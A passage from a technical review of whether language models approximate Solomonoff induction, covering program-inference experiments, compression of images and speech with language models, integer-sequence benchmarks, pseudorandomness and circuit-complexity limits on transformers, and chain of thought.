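The models' switches from right answers to wrong ones are harder to explain. These tasks have no noise, so each example can only eliminate wrong programs, and the posterior weight of the true program never falls. A Bayesian predictor may still switch from a right answer to a wrong one if an example eliminates other programs that supported the right answer. The exact mixture switched from right to wrong 46 times and from wrong to right 406 times, and it had corrected every such error by the eighth example. The language models switched from right to wrong 6,545 times and from wrong to right 13,702 times. In 24 percent of the cases where a model had found the right answer at some point, it was wrong after eight examples.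 A mixture with a different prior could produce some of these reversals, so they don't rule out every mixture. But 41 percent of the wrong answers exactly matched an output in the prompt, rising to 70 percent after eight examples, which looks more like copying than weighing programs.

Larger models gave more right answers but were not detectably closer to the exact mixture. Instruction tuning moved both model families tested further from the mixture, which seems to conflict with the small effects that Zenil and colleagues found. The end marker may explain this too, because ranking the models by their full forecasts gave a very different order from ranking them by their forecasts of 0s and 1s alone. Chat training teaches a model when to end a message, which could change the probability it gives the end marker without changing how it infers programs.

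### Length weighting against equal weighting

Zenil and colleagues also compared prediction methods on 48 binary sequences, taken equally from four families of simple rules. Each method saw 16 bits and had to predict the next 64. A mixture that gave equal weight to every rule consistent with the 16 bits was right 74.8 percent of the time. The length-weighted mixture, the closest to Solomonoff induction, was right 65.4 percent of the time. A small transformer reached 54.4 percent, little better than guessing.

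The transformer's result is weak evidence about language models because the transformer had trained only on the 16 bits it was given, so it could not learn from other sequences how such rules behave. The mixtures, by contrast, had a list of 11,250 candidate rules that included the right one.

Equal weighting could succeed here because the length-weighted mixture was not guaranteed the lowest average loss on these targets. If two rules fit all 16 bits and one has a description 10 bits shorter, the length-weighted mixture favours the shorter one by about 1,000 to 1. That helps if short rules are that much more common, but the researchers had chosen 12 targets from each family instead of drawing them with probability 2^-L. Solomonoff's bound limits only the total error, so it allows the mixture to make some mistakes when the longer rule is correct.

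Two other mixtures used the complexity estimators pyBDM and pyCDM as priors and were right 64.3 and 71.7 percent of the time. The pyCDM version identified the exact continuation most often, in 37.5 percent of cases, compared with 16.7 percent for equal weighting. The researchers have a stake in this comparison. Zenil helped develop the method behind pyBDM and other methods that the paper recommends for approximating Solomonoff induction. Zenil also founded Oxford Immune Algorithmics, with which all three authors are affiliated, and leads the team behind SuperARC, a competing test of AI systems, according to King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence*. However, the paper reports that equal weighting, which uses none of these estimators, had the highest accuracy.

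## Number sequences, symbol patterns and data that are not text

A universal predictor should learn to continue any sequence that a program can produce, whether its symbols stand for words, pixels or numbers. Language models train mostly on text, so other kinds of data test how general their predictive ability is.

### Early demonstrations

In *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023), Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues gave language models a few examples of a rule and had them apply it to a new input. If "5 3 0" becomes "3 5" and "7 6 1" becomes "6 7", then "4 8 5" should become "8 4", because the rule swaps the first two digits and drops the third. They also tested models on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 800 puzzles. In each puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to produce the output grid for a new input. With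 the grids written as digits, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 solved 85 puzzles, compared with 130 for an earlier brute-force search over hand-written grid operations.

Because some of the puzzles may have been in the training data, the team replaced the digits with random tokens from the vocabulary, so that an 8 might become "falls". The model still solved 44 puzzles on average. On newly generated string puzzles, its accuracy was 75 percent with ordinary symbols and 58 percent with random ones. Renaming the symbols doesn't change the rule, so an ideal predictor would do worse only until it had worked out the new names. The model evidently had some general skill with patterns, but it also depended on familiar symbols.

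In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023), Gruver, Finzi and colleagues wrote numerical series as strings of digits and had GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 continue them. The forecasts were about as good as those of models trained for the task, and sometimes better. Gruver and colleagues attribute this to the models' bias towards simplicity and repetition, which suits seasonal data. But copying last year's values would also do well on such data. GPT-4 sometimes did worse than GPT-3, partly because of how it splits numbers into tokens. *Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?* (2025) notes that models used without further training may fall short of fine-tuned ones, especially on specialised series.

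### Compressing images and sound

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) measured how well language models predict other kinds of data by using them as compressors. It used arithmetic coding, which represents a file as one number between 0 and 1. The encoder starts with the full interval and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the part for the actual symbol, divides that part the same way for the second symbol, and so on. Suppose the file is 01, and the model gives 0 a probability of 1/2 and then 1 a probability of 1/4. The first step leaves the interval from 0 to 0.5, and the second leaves its top quarter, from 0.375 to 0.5. Every number in that range starts with 011 in binary, so three bits identify the file. A decoder with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the symbols.

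The team tested Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model trained on websites, books and code, on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original. PNG and FLAC are standard formats for images and audio.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Images, counting the model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 70.7 |
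| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 57.9 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 58.5 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 61.9 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 216.5 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion weights | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 262.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,048 |

(The paper's abstract gives lower figures for the largest model, 43.4 percent for images and 16.4 for speech.)

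The largest model compressed images and speech better than the formats designed for them, even though it saw only 2,048 bytes at a time. It must have picked up the statistics of each image patch or recording from the context. Many of these statistics could be fairly simple, since neighbouring pixels and successive sound samples tend to be similar. The small transformer more than doubled the size of the images and speech, because it had learned the statistics of Wikipedia and gave very low probabilities to the image and speech data.

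The last column adds the size of the model, because the file can't be decoded without it. If the model's size weren't counted, a compressor could score well by containing a copy of the test file. Kolmogorov complexity likewise counts the whole program. At 2 bytes per weight, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes. The model saves about 10 percentage points over LZMA2 on images, so it would have to compress about 1.4 terabytes of them before the savings matched its own size. The raw figures are more useful for judging how well a model predicts unfamiliar data. Leaving out the model's size amounts to treating the trained model as part of the reference machine.

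Developers can avoid storing a network's weights by having the decoder train the same network on the data as it decodes. Some of the best text compressors work this way. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026) report in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* that the leading program on one benchmark compresses a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 97 megabytes, including the program itself. Chinchilla's output for Wikipedia is smaller, at 83 megabytes, but that excludes its 140 gigabytes of weights.

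### Small networks trained on raw bytes

In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) tested whether models small enough to save more space than their weights take up would also transfer to new data. They trained transformers with up to about 20 million weights on 165 gigabytes of text, images, audio or mixtures of these. They then compressed a gigabyte of each kind of data from sources the models had not seen, and included the size of the weights in the compressed size.

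The models did well on the kinds of data included in their training. They reduced audio to 48.7 percent of its size, compared with 53.8 percent for FLAC, and text to 21.7 percent, compared with 28.6 percent for LZMA2. They reduced images to 28.5 percent, which beat PNG at 42.6 percent but not the newer JPEG-XL at 26.0 percent. The models failed to beat standard compressors on kinds of data missing from training. Training on 33 gigabytes of text alone gave better text compression than training on 82.5 gigabytes of text mixed with an equal amount of audio or images. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues report no sign of universal compression emerging.

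The weights can't explain the failure, because they added at most about 4 percentage points. The team suggests that small and very large models differ in kind. The training data may also matter. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's model, which trained on a new synthetic system in every sequence, did beat gzip on music and speech. A network trained on a single kind of data can lower its loss a lot by memorising patterns common to that data, so it has less need to learn to adapt.

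### One prefix, two rules

The obvious continuation of the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 is 32. Another is 31, because 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 31 are the largest numbers of regions you can divide a circle into by joining every pair of points on its edge, for one to six points.

To compare the rules by length, we can use the code from Ganeshan (2026), in *Where Induction Runs Out*. It describes a sequence by a recurrence, a formula that computes each term from earlier ones, and charges for the coefficients and the starting terms. Doubling costs 16 bits. The simplest recurrence with constant coefficients for the circle needs the last five terms:

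5 × 16 − 10 × 8 + 10 × 4 − 5 × 2 + 1 = 31

The circle rule takes 74 bits to describe, 58 more than doubling, so a mixture that weights the two rules by length favours 32 as the next term by a factor of 2^58. If the next term is 31 instead, doubling is ruled out and the mixture's total loss is 74 bits, the length of the circle rule. The exact odds depend on the description language. A language with a short symbol for binomial coefficients would describe the circle rule in fewer bits and narrow the gap.

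A predictor based on frequencies can't distinguish between the rules. A version of the KT code for the numbers 1 to 64 would give each of the five numbers seen so far a probability of 4.1 percent and every other number, including 31 and 32, a probability of 1.4 percent.

Ganeshan's tests don't show how language models continue this prefix, because every prompt contained 20 terms. By the 20th term, doubling has reached 524,288 and the circle sequence only 5,036. A language model given only the first five terms would probably favour 32, because powers of two are so common in text. That answer would match the length-weighted forecast, but it could come entirely from memory. A sequence that has a short rule but rarely appears in text would give better evidence.

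### Recall and induction on integer sequences

The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) is a public database with nearly 400,000 entries, many of which are likely to be in training data. Ganeshan tested three models on 60 of its sequences. Each model saw 20 terms and had to give the next three, a formula if it found one, its confidence and whether it recognised the sequence. For sequences that follow a single recurrence throughout, the numbers of correct answers were:

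| Model | All | Recognised | Not recognised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 of 17 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 7 |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 20 | 4 of 11 | 4 of 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 of 20 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 14 |

Ganeshan had expected the models to make confident mistakes mainly on sequences with no recurrence, but on those they usually answered that they had found no formula. Llama was confidently wrong on 13 of the 20 sequences with a recurrence and 4 of the 19 without one. Claude was confidently wrong about as often on both kinds, with 3 of 17 and 2 of 17.

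Ganeshan concludes that benchmarks built from the OEIS largely measure memorisation. The evidence is convincing for Llama, but recognising a sequence made no clear difference to GPT-4o's results, and the gap between Claude's results on recognised and unrecognised sequences could easily be chance. The models themselves reported which sequences they recognised, and these reports may be unreliable. All three models are now old. Each answer came from a single call in a fixed format, so the results are weak evidence of what the models could do with extended reasoning or by running code.

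Predicting a term in one pass is hard even for networks trained on the database. *IntSeqBERT* (2026) describes a transformer that represents each number by its size and its remainders after division. This model correctly predicted the final term of 19 percent of test sequences, while an ordinary transformer did so for under 3 percent.

One way to prevent recall is to use new sequences. *Benchmarking Large Language Models with Integer Sequence Generation Tasks* (2024) asked models to write code for the 500 sequences most recently added to the OEIS in two difficulty classes. This becomes less effective as later models train on newer copies of the database.

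Another way is to use a model that has never trained on numbers. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich gave such a model pairs of three-digit numbers, each labelled with which was larger. After 8,192 examples, it was right 97 percent of the time when one number was half the other, but only 68 percent of the time when they differed by a fifteenth. A short program can compare digits exactly, so M would make only a limited number of mistakes. The model seems instead to have learned to compare sizes approximately. It did better at counting upwards. By the time it reached three-digit numbers, it could produce the next one exactly unless this required a carry, which it learned by the time it reached four- or five-digit numbers.

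Language models can do more with integer sequences when they can reason in writing and use tools. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, gave language models 492 open conjectures from the OEIS, written in the language of the proof checker Lean. With simple tools and a budget of $50 per attempt, they resolved 147. With $200 per attempt, the best model resolved 44 percent of a random sample of 100. This is strong mathematical ability, but it comes from searching for a proof over many steps, so it is not evidence about whether a model's next-token probabilities match M's.

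### Writing the shortest program

A model that can write code could also search for the short program directly. *The KoLMogorov Test*, by Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025), gives a model a sequence of bytes and asks for the shortest program that prints it. One 74-byte (592-bit) example consists of several runs of increasing numbers, a repeated piece and some arbitrary numbers. Gzip can't shorten it, but a language model with arithmetic coding compresses it to 416 bits, and a program that describes the runs takes 320 bits.

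GPT-4o wrote a correct Python program for 45 percent of synthetic sequences, and Llama 3.1 405B for 33 percent. On 128-byte pieces of real data, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 36 percent for 8-bit audio to 84 percent for a format that records features of speech. These scores mean little, because over 95 percent of the correct programs in a sample from the two models just wrote out the input in some form. On every kind of data, GPT-4o's correct programs were longer on average than the gzipped data, even when the programs were gzipped too. The researchers attribute this partly to gzip being poorly suited to short Python programs. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, did about as well as GPT-4o.

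The researchers also trained a model with 8 billion weights on a million pairs of programs and outputs. It wrote correct programs for 92.5 percent of the synthetic sequences, and these programs averaged 56 percent of the size of the gzipped sequences. On real data its accuracy was close to zero. The simple language it had learned has no recursion and may not allow short programs for real data, but the model's programs usually failed even to reproduce the input.

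These models date from 2024, and current ones write much better compression software. In *The Case for Synthesized Data Compression* (2026), frontier models wrote compressors for five database workloads, and these compressors improved on the best existing trade-offs between file size and decompression speed. A byte-by-byte check rejected any program that failed to restore the data. The task differs from finding the shortest program because speed also counts, but the results show that agents can find useful structure in a particular dataset and turn it into working code.

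### Solving a puzzle without pretraining

In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) describe CompressARC, a system that starts with random weights for each ARC puzzle and learns only from that puzzle. The idea is that the shortest program that prints all the known grids, with any output allowed for the missing one, will probably follow the puzzle's rule to fill it in.

Searching through all programs would take too long, so CompressARC searches within a single template. A list of random numbers, z, goes into a network with 76,000 weights, which outputs a probability for each colour in every cell. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights and the distribution of z to reduce

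KL(distribution of z ‖ standard bell curve) + log loss on the known grids

The first term approximates the number of bits needed to specify z, and the second the number needed to correct the network's output. The loss doesn't include the missing grid. After 2,000 steps, or about 20 minutes, the network's output for that grid is the answer.

In one puzzle, the rule colours boxes by which side of the grid they are on. By the end of training, most of z carried no information. The rest included the positions of the lines between the boxes and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person would describe the rule.

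CompressARC solved 20 percent of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75 percent of the training puzzles, with two guesses per puzzle. A standard image network trained on one puzzle at a time solved 0.75 percent. OpenAI's o3, a pretrained reasoning model, had scored 87.5 percent on a different, semi-private set in 2024.

The method is only loosely a search for short programs, because the loss leaves out the weights, which are different for each puzzle. At 16 bits each, the weights would take about 1.2 million bits, while a grid of 900 cells in ten colours takes about 3,000. Liao and Gu also designed the network for ARC, using the training puzzles as a guide. The network treats rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of a puzzle alike, and it has built-in operations for shifting and extending shapes. In Solomonoff's terms, they chose a reference machine on which the rules of such puzzles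 have short descriptions. The result is good evidence that compression can generalise from a handful of examples once people have supplied a suitable machine, but a universal predictor would have to work without a machine made for the task.

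## Limits on what transformers and other computable predictors can predict

Every computable predictor fails on some sequence that a program can print. If standard cryptography is secure, every fast predictor also fails on sequences that are quick to generate. Transformers are further limited because they perform only a fixed number of sequential steps before each token.

### A sequence that defeats its predictor

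For every computable predictor of binary sequences, there is a computable sequence that it never learns to predict. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor, printing the symbol to which it gives the lower probability (or 1 if there is a tie), feeding that symbol back to the predictor, and repeating. The predictor never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least 1 bit on every symbol.

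The defeating sequence can be very simple. The KT code, which predicts from symbol counts, starts by giving 1 a probability of 50 percent, so the procedure prints 1. KT then gives 1 a probability of 75 percent, so the procedure prints 0. The counts are now equal again, and the pattern repeats as 101010...

M predicts all these sequences well. If the predictor's program takes 1,000 bits and the loop around it takes 50, M's total loss is at most 1,050 bits, while the predictor's loss is at least a million bits on the first million symbols. We can't use the same procedure against M because no program can compute M's forecasts. Any predictor with a finite total loss on every computable sequence is therefore uncomputable.

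Computable substitutes for M also depend more on the choice of reference machine. Versions of M built on different machines converge to the same forecasts on data from a computable source, but *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that different computable approximations do not always converge.

### Powerful predictors must be complex

A computable predictor might still learn every sequence that has a short program. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows that a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least n, minus a constant. Legg counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes on it, with no limit on data or computing time.

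The proof uses the sequence that defeats the predictor p. The program for this sequence is c bits longer than the program for p, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c. If p learns every sequence of complexity at most n, the sequence that defeats it must have complexity above n. Therefore K(p) > n − c.

A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences, but it can't learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. For example, a predictor that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, however complex its beginning.

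Legg also shows that a complexity of slightly more than n bits is enough. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. A predictor that stores h can run all the programs in parallel until h of them have printed enough symbols, then follow one that matches the data. The number h takes about n bits to write down, and no algorithm can calculate it for every n.

This has a consequence for language models, where a fairly short training program produces a model with billions of weights. Anyone with the training code, the data and the random seed can recompute the weights, so

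K(model) ≤ K(training code) + K(data) + K(seed) + c

Suppose the code takes a million bits, and the data come from a random-program sampler whose code and seed add 10,000 bits. The trained model's complexity is then not much more than a million bits, even if the model has a trillion weights, and it fails to predict some sequence of about that complexity. Training on human text can raise the limit because text contains information that isn't in the code. But complexity alone doesn't make a predictor powerful, since a network with random weights is complex and predicts badly. We also have no reason to expect text to contain a number like h.

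The theorem matters less than it may seem, because the sequences it relies on can be extremely slow to compute. Legg describes one short predictor that learns every sequence for which, once n is large enough, some program prints the first n symbols in fewer than 2^n steps. After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next symbol using the first program whose output matches the symbols seen so far. It can fail only on sequences that take exponentially long to compute. However, it is useless in practice, because after 40 symbols it has to run about 2 trillion programs for 2 trillion steps each.

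If people can run a predictor, they can easily compute a sequence that defeats it. For a language model, this takes one run of the model per token. Such a sequence is unlikely to occur unless somebody constructs it deliberately, so the diagonal argument implies little about ordinary data.

### Pseudorandom sequences

Cryptography provides sequences that no fast predictor can predict well. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a much longer string. It is secure if no efficient algorithm can distinguish its output from coin tosses noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the seed.

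Suppose the seed has 256 bits, the generator's program has 2,000 bits, and the output has a million bits. The program and seed together form a 2,256-bit program for the output, so M's total loss is at most 2,256 bits. Once M has identified the generator, each further bit of output rules out about half of the remaining seeds. After about 256 bits, usually only one seed is left, and M can predict the rest of the output almost perfectly. A computer could imitate this by trying all 2^256 seeds, but that is too many to try in practice.

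An efficient predictor has to lose almost the full million bits. On coin tosses, the chance that a given predictor saves at least 20 bits in total is at most 2^-20, or about one in a million, because its probabilities for all possible strings can't add up to more than one. If an efficient predictor saved that much on the generator's output noticeably more often, we could use the saving to tell the output from coin tosses, and the generator would not be secure.

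Conversely, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) explains a 1982 argument by Yao that turns any method of distinguishing a generator's output from random bits into a predictor of that output. If the method has an advantage of ε and the output has ℓ bits, the predictor correctly guesses the next bit at a random position with probability at least 1/2 + ε/(2ℓ). A generator's output is therefore pseudorandom exactly when no efficient algorithm can predict its next bit noticeably better than chance.

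Many everyday random-number generators aren't secure in this sense, and transformers can learn to predict them. A linear congruential generator multiplies the last number by a, adds c and keeps the remainder after division by m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, a generator that starts at 1 next produces 8, 11, 10 and 5. The numbers alternate between odd and even, so the lowest bit of each one is predictable.

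*(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) reports on transformers trained on sequences from linear congruential generators, which compute each number from the previous one, x, as (ax + c) mod m. With m fixed at values as large as 2^32, the transformers could predict new sequences whose a and c were absent from training. They could also predict sequences with new values of m, by first estimating m from the context and then using its prime factors. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) tested permuted congruential generators, which scramble the bits before output. With a 16-bit internal state and 8-bit outputs, a single model was more than 90 percent accurate on every variant after 512 numbers.

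That is still far from ideal prediction. Even if the starting state, a and c were all unknown 16-bit numbers, they would contain only 48 bits of information, about as much as six outputs, so an exhaustive search could usually identify the sequence from a few more than six.

### Universal prediction and cryptography

Secure pseudorandom generators exist exactly when one-way functions do. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) cites a result by Impagliazzo and Levin that universal extrapolation is infeasible exactly when one-way functions exist. Universal extrapolation is the prediction task of efficiently continuing the output of any polynomial-time program.

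Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a time limit. The paper itself proves that if computing this length exactly is hard for typical strings, then one-way functions exist. Meta-complexity is the study of how hard such problems about complexity are to solve.

Forecasting with a time-limited version of M is harder than sampling from it, which Grau-Moya and colleagues did easily. Any output will do as a sample, but a forecast requires outputs that begin with a given prefix. We could run random programs and discard every output that doesn't match, but a prefix with a probability of 2^-50 turns up only once in about 2^50 runs. According to *Learning with Simulators* (2026), the probabilities in such a universal distribution can be calculated efficiently, roughly speaking, only if there are no one-way functions.

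According to Goldberg and colleagues, Hirahara and Nanashima recently showed that an efficient predictor could learn any source with a short, fast program if an efficient algorithm could distinguish strings that have such a program from strings that have no short program at all. Their method divides the sequence into blocks. Candidate programs receive all the earlier blocks as extra input, and their output must match only the symbols seen so far in the current block, which keeps the search manageable.

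The efficient method's guarantee requires more data. Suppose a binary source has a program of 1,000 bits, and we want forecasts within 0.1 of the true probabilities at 90 percent of positions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Solomonoff induction needs about a million symbols, and the bound for the efficient method is about 10^14. Whether an efficient method can match the smaller figure is an open problem.

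An efficient universal predictor would also break every secure generator, so the result's assumption that one-way functions don't exist is probably false. Goldberg and colleagues call this assumption "seemingly implausible". They add that the success of machine learning isn't evidence for it, because the theorems require success on every efficiently computable source, and nobody has shown that practical systems achieve this.

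A language model can predict text well without meeting that standard. Hirahara and Nanashima also characterise which individual sources can be efficiently predicted to within a constant error. These are the sources whose output has nearly the shortest possible descriptions on average, even when a fast program has to print each block from the blocks before it. Nobody knows how closely human text fits this condition.

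### A fixed number of layers

A transformer makes each prediction by passing information through its layers once. If it has 100 layers, the longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before is about 100 layers long, whether the input has ten tokens or a million. A longer input only adds positions that the network processes in parallel.

Complexity theorists describe this limit with circuits. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth (the length of the longest path from input to output) is fixed and their number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length. The gates compute NOT, AND, OR and MAJORITY (which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1), and all except NOT can take any number of inputs.

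*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs by Merrill and Sabharwal and others that transformers can solve only problems in TC0 if they answer immediately and calculate with a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. The basic method is to replace every operation in a layer with a small circuit. The circuit needs MAJORITY gates because attention averages over many positions. Since the number of layers is fixed, so is the depth of the whole circuit.

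Working out the final order of five cups after a long list of swaps, such as "swap cups 2 and 4", is a task that probably lies outside TC0. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can do this for lists of every length unless TC0 equals NC1, a class that allows circuits whose depth grows with log n but whose gates have at most two inputs. Researchers generally expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved it. A fixed depth is enough for four cups, because the group of rearrangements of four objects, unlike that of five, can be broken down into simple counters.

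Problems that seem to need many more steps, such as evaluating an arbitrary logic circuit, are outside TC0 unless TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. No one has proved whether it does.

A short program can print random swaps followed by the final order of the cups, so M would soon predict the order correctly. But if TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer that answers immediately must fail on some long lists of swaps. The task would be much easier if the sequence also showed the order after every swap, because the transformer would then need to apply only one swap to the latest order.

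### Shortcuts and their failures

A transformer can imitate a process using fewer layers than the process has steps. Liu and colleagues prove that it can follow any rule with a fixed number of internal states over T symbols using a number of layers proportional to log T. The transformer combines changes in pairs instead of applying them one at a time. If each change is a swap, the first round combines each pair of neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement, the next combines pairs of those rearrangements, and ten rounds reduce 1,024 swaps to a single rearrangement.

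Some shortcuts are even shallower. A single layer can decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s (the parity problem) by counting the 1s with attention and then checking whether the total is odd.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 such rules, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every rule, including the one for five cups, the best of 20 runs was over 99 percent accurate on new sequences of the same kind. This result is consistent with the theorem, which is about sequences of unlimited length. But training was unstable, and accuracy fell on longer sequences or when the mix of symbols changed.

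Parity shows why this happens. A random string of 100 bits nearly always has between 35 and 65 ones. A network that learns which counts in this range are odd will do well in training, but it may not have learned how to classify a string with 80 ones. LSTMs, which update their state one symbol at a time, stayed perfectly accurate in these tests.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in a larger study, *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, in which they trained 20,910 models on the 15 tasks that Grau-Moya and colleagues later reused. The training sequences had up to 40 symbols, and the test sequences had 41 to 500. The table shows each architecture's best percentage of correct output symbols on some of the tasks. Delétang and colleagues counted 90 percent or more as success.

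| Task | Guessing | RNN | LSTM | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN | Transformer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Parity | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Simple modular arithmetic | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 24.2 |
| Reversing a string | 50 | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 |
| Duplicating a string | 50 | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 |
| Binary addition | 50 | 50.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 100 | 54.3 |
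| Sorting digits | 20 | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

The recurrent networks roughly followed the hierarchy. Plain RNNs solved the tasks that need a fixed number of states, networks with a stack could reverse strings, and networks with a tape could duplicate strings and add numbers. Transformers didn't fit the pattern. They passed only one of the four lowest-level tasks, a worse result than Young and Witbrock's account of the study suggests.

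The limits of TC0 can't explain the result for parity, since a transformer with suitable weights can solve it. Training didn't find a solution that worked at new lengths. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the positional encodings caused this failure, as Grau-Moya and colleagues did when their networks failed on long program outputs. In Delétang and colleagues' study, the network's internal activity at length 50 resembled its activity at the training lengths, but at length 150 it was completely different. More training data didn't help. They acknowledge that weights that solve these tasks might exist, even though their training procedure didn't find any.

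### Using written output as memory

In the main version of those tests, the networks couldn't read their own output, but a language model can, because its output becomes part of its input. If the model writes out intermediate results, which is called chain of thought, each new token gives it another pass through all its layers. It can track the cups by writing down their order after every swap.

A transformer can imitate a Turing machine if it writes out enough steps. Each token records what the machine wrote, which way it moved and what state it is in. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the moves so far and looks up what the machine last wrote at that position. For example, suppose the machine writes a 1, moves right, writes a 0 and moves left. The moves cancel out, so the machine is back where it wrote the 1.

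The power of a transformer depends on how many steps it can write for an input of length n. The results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect, together with one about fixed-state problems from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), give the following picture:

| Number of written steps | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or proportional to log n | Only problems in TC0 |
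| Proportional to n | All problems that need a fixed number of states, and none that need more than about n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly those solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can solve |

The results in the middle two rows assume simplified attention that gives equal weight to all positions with the highest score. Earlier proofs of the result in the last row also used simplified attention, with unlimited precision. In 2026, Jiang and colleagues proved that result for ordinary softmax attention with precision that grows only with log n.

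A short chain of thought therefore adds little, at least in theory. In 2025, Bavandpour and colleagues found the minimum number of steps needed for several standard problems, again for simplified attention. A looped transformer instead passes information through the same layers repeatedly without writing anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes results showing that looped transformers can do everything a deterministic chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds. With only about log n rounds, they can do strictly more, assuming standard conjectures.

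Written reasoning removes a transformer's limit on sequential steps, but the other two limits remain. A transformer that reasons for a polynomial number of steps is still an efficient computation, so it can't predict the output of a secure pseudorandom generator. And if the whole procedure is computable, it fails to predict some computable sequence.

Reasoning also complicates the comparison with M, which gives a probability for the very next symbol. A model that reasons first may reach different forecasts depending on what it happens to write. Its overall forecast is the average

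p(next symbol) = sum over reasoning texts r of p(r) × p(next symbol | r)

If two texts are equally likely and lead to forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1, the average forecast is 0.5. Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so we would have to estimate the average from samples. The log loss in pretraining doesn't measure this average.

### From theory to real models

All these results are about what a network can compute with some setting of its weights. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* stresses that a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that a model can learn to use intermediate steps. Delétang and colleagues make the same point about architectures that can in theory run any program, noting that gradient descent can't search all the possible weights. Limits on what a transformer can express still apply to trained models, because those limits hold for every setting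 of the weights.

Some evidence suggests that training can find step-by-step solutions. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write out the state after each symbol, with attention that favoured recent positions, and the networks remained perfectly accurate on longer sequences. But the training data included every intermediate state, which ordinary text often leaves out.

Real models also have fixed precision. To average over n positions, attention must give each a weight of 1/n, which a fixed number of bits can't represent accurately once n is large enough. In theory, fixed precision reduces the transformer to circuits without MAJORITY gates, which can't compute parity. Writing out roughly log n intermediate steps doesn't remove this limit. The Turing-machine proofs avoid it by increasing precision as the text grows. Doubling the length requires only a constant number of extra bits,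 but real models don't add any.

A fixed context window is also an obstacle. It can hold only finitely many different texts, so a model that always chooses the most likely token must eventually repeat itself. Any physical computer also has finite memory, so this alone is a weak objection. The more practical problem is that the construction above uses one token per step of the Turing machine, so a window of 256,000 tokens allows at most 256,000 steps. An ordinary processor can perform that many in less than a millisecond.

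## Whether internet text teaches universal induction or a model of human writing

The limits on computation in the last section apply to every language model, but they don't determine what a model approximates within them. It could approximate M, or it could approximate a predictor of human writing that seems general because people write about so many things.

### The case for each view

Grau-Moya and colleagues say one could argue that a language model's ability to generalise from examples in its prompt is "a sign of a rough approximation of Solomonoff induction". They reason that training on enormous, varied text forces a model to infer what is behind each document, and that models build internal algorithms to do so. The text includes computer code, tables, chess games and number sequences as well as prose, and a model with limited memory can't store a separate method for each. A general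 method of finding patterns would lower the loss on all of them. This would explain how Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, could compress images and speech.

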